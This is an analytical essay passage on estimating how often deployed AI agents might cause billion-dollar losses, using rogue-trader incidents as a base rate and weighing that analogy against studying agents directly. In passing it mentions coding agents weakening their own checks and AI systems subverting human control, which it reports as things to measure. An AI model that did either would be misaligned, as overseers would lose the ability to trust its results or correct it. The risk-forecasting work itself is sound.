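The best argument for using rogue traders is that their record includes billion-dollar losses. No publicly known incident with AI agents has cost close to $1 billion, so a forecast based only on those incidents has no direct evidence about losses that large. The trading record also provides a baseline for questioning extreme forecasts. Someone who expects Anthropic's 30,000 agents to cause ten $1 billion losses a year is predicting about 250 times the trader-year estimate, and should be able to explain why.

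Critics can reply that the explanation is easy to supply. Switching from trader-years to decisions changes the estimate by a factor of 16 without any evidence about AI. The estimates based on known cases range from 0.005 to 0.65 a year before any adjustment for motive or monitoring. Traders also can't copy themselves, and banks don't replace their whole staff with more capable people every few months. On this view, any number taken from rogue trading is a guess that looks like a measurement, and researchers would do better to study AI agents directly.

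Studying AI agents directly is the better source for common failures. We learn more from Zhang's two groups of sessions about how often coding agents weaken their own checks than we could from any count of traders. Direct study is much less useful for rare disasters, because a record of small failures leaves the same gap as the restaurant theft data. The trading record is therefore most useful as a check on a forecast built from AI data. It can show that a forecast leaves out concealment or large losses, but it is too imprecise to correct a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten.

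AI companies could reduce the need for the comparison with rogue traders by publishing data on their own systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies track incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, among other measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. Outsiders could calculate a rate from this count only if the companies also published the number of runs, the share they reviewed and the model involved in each incident.
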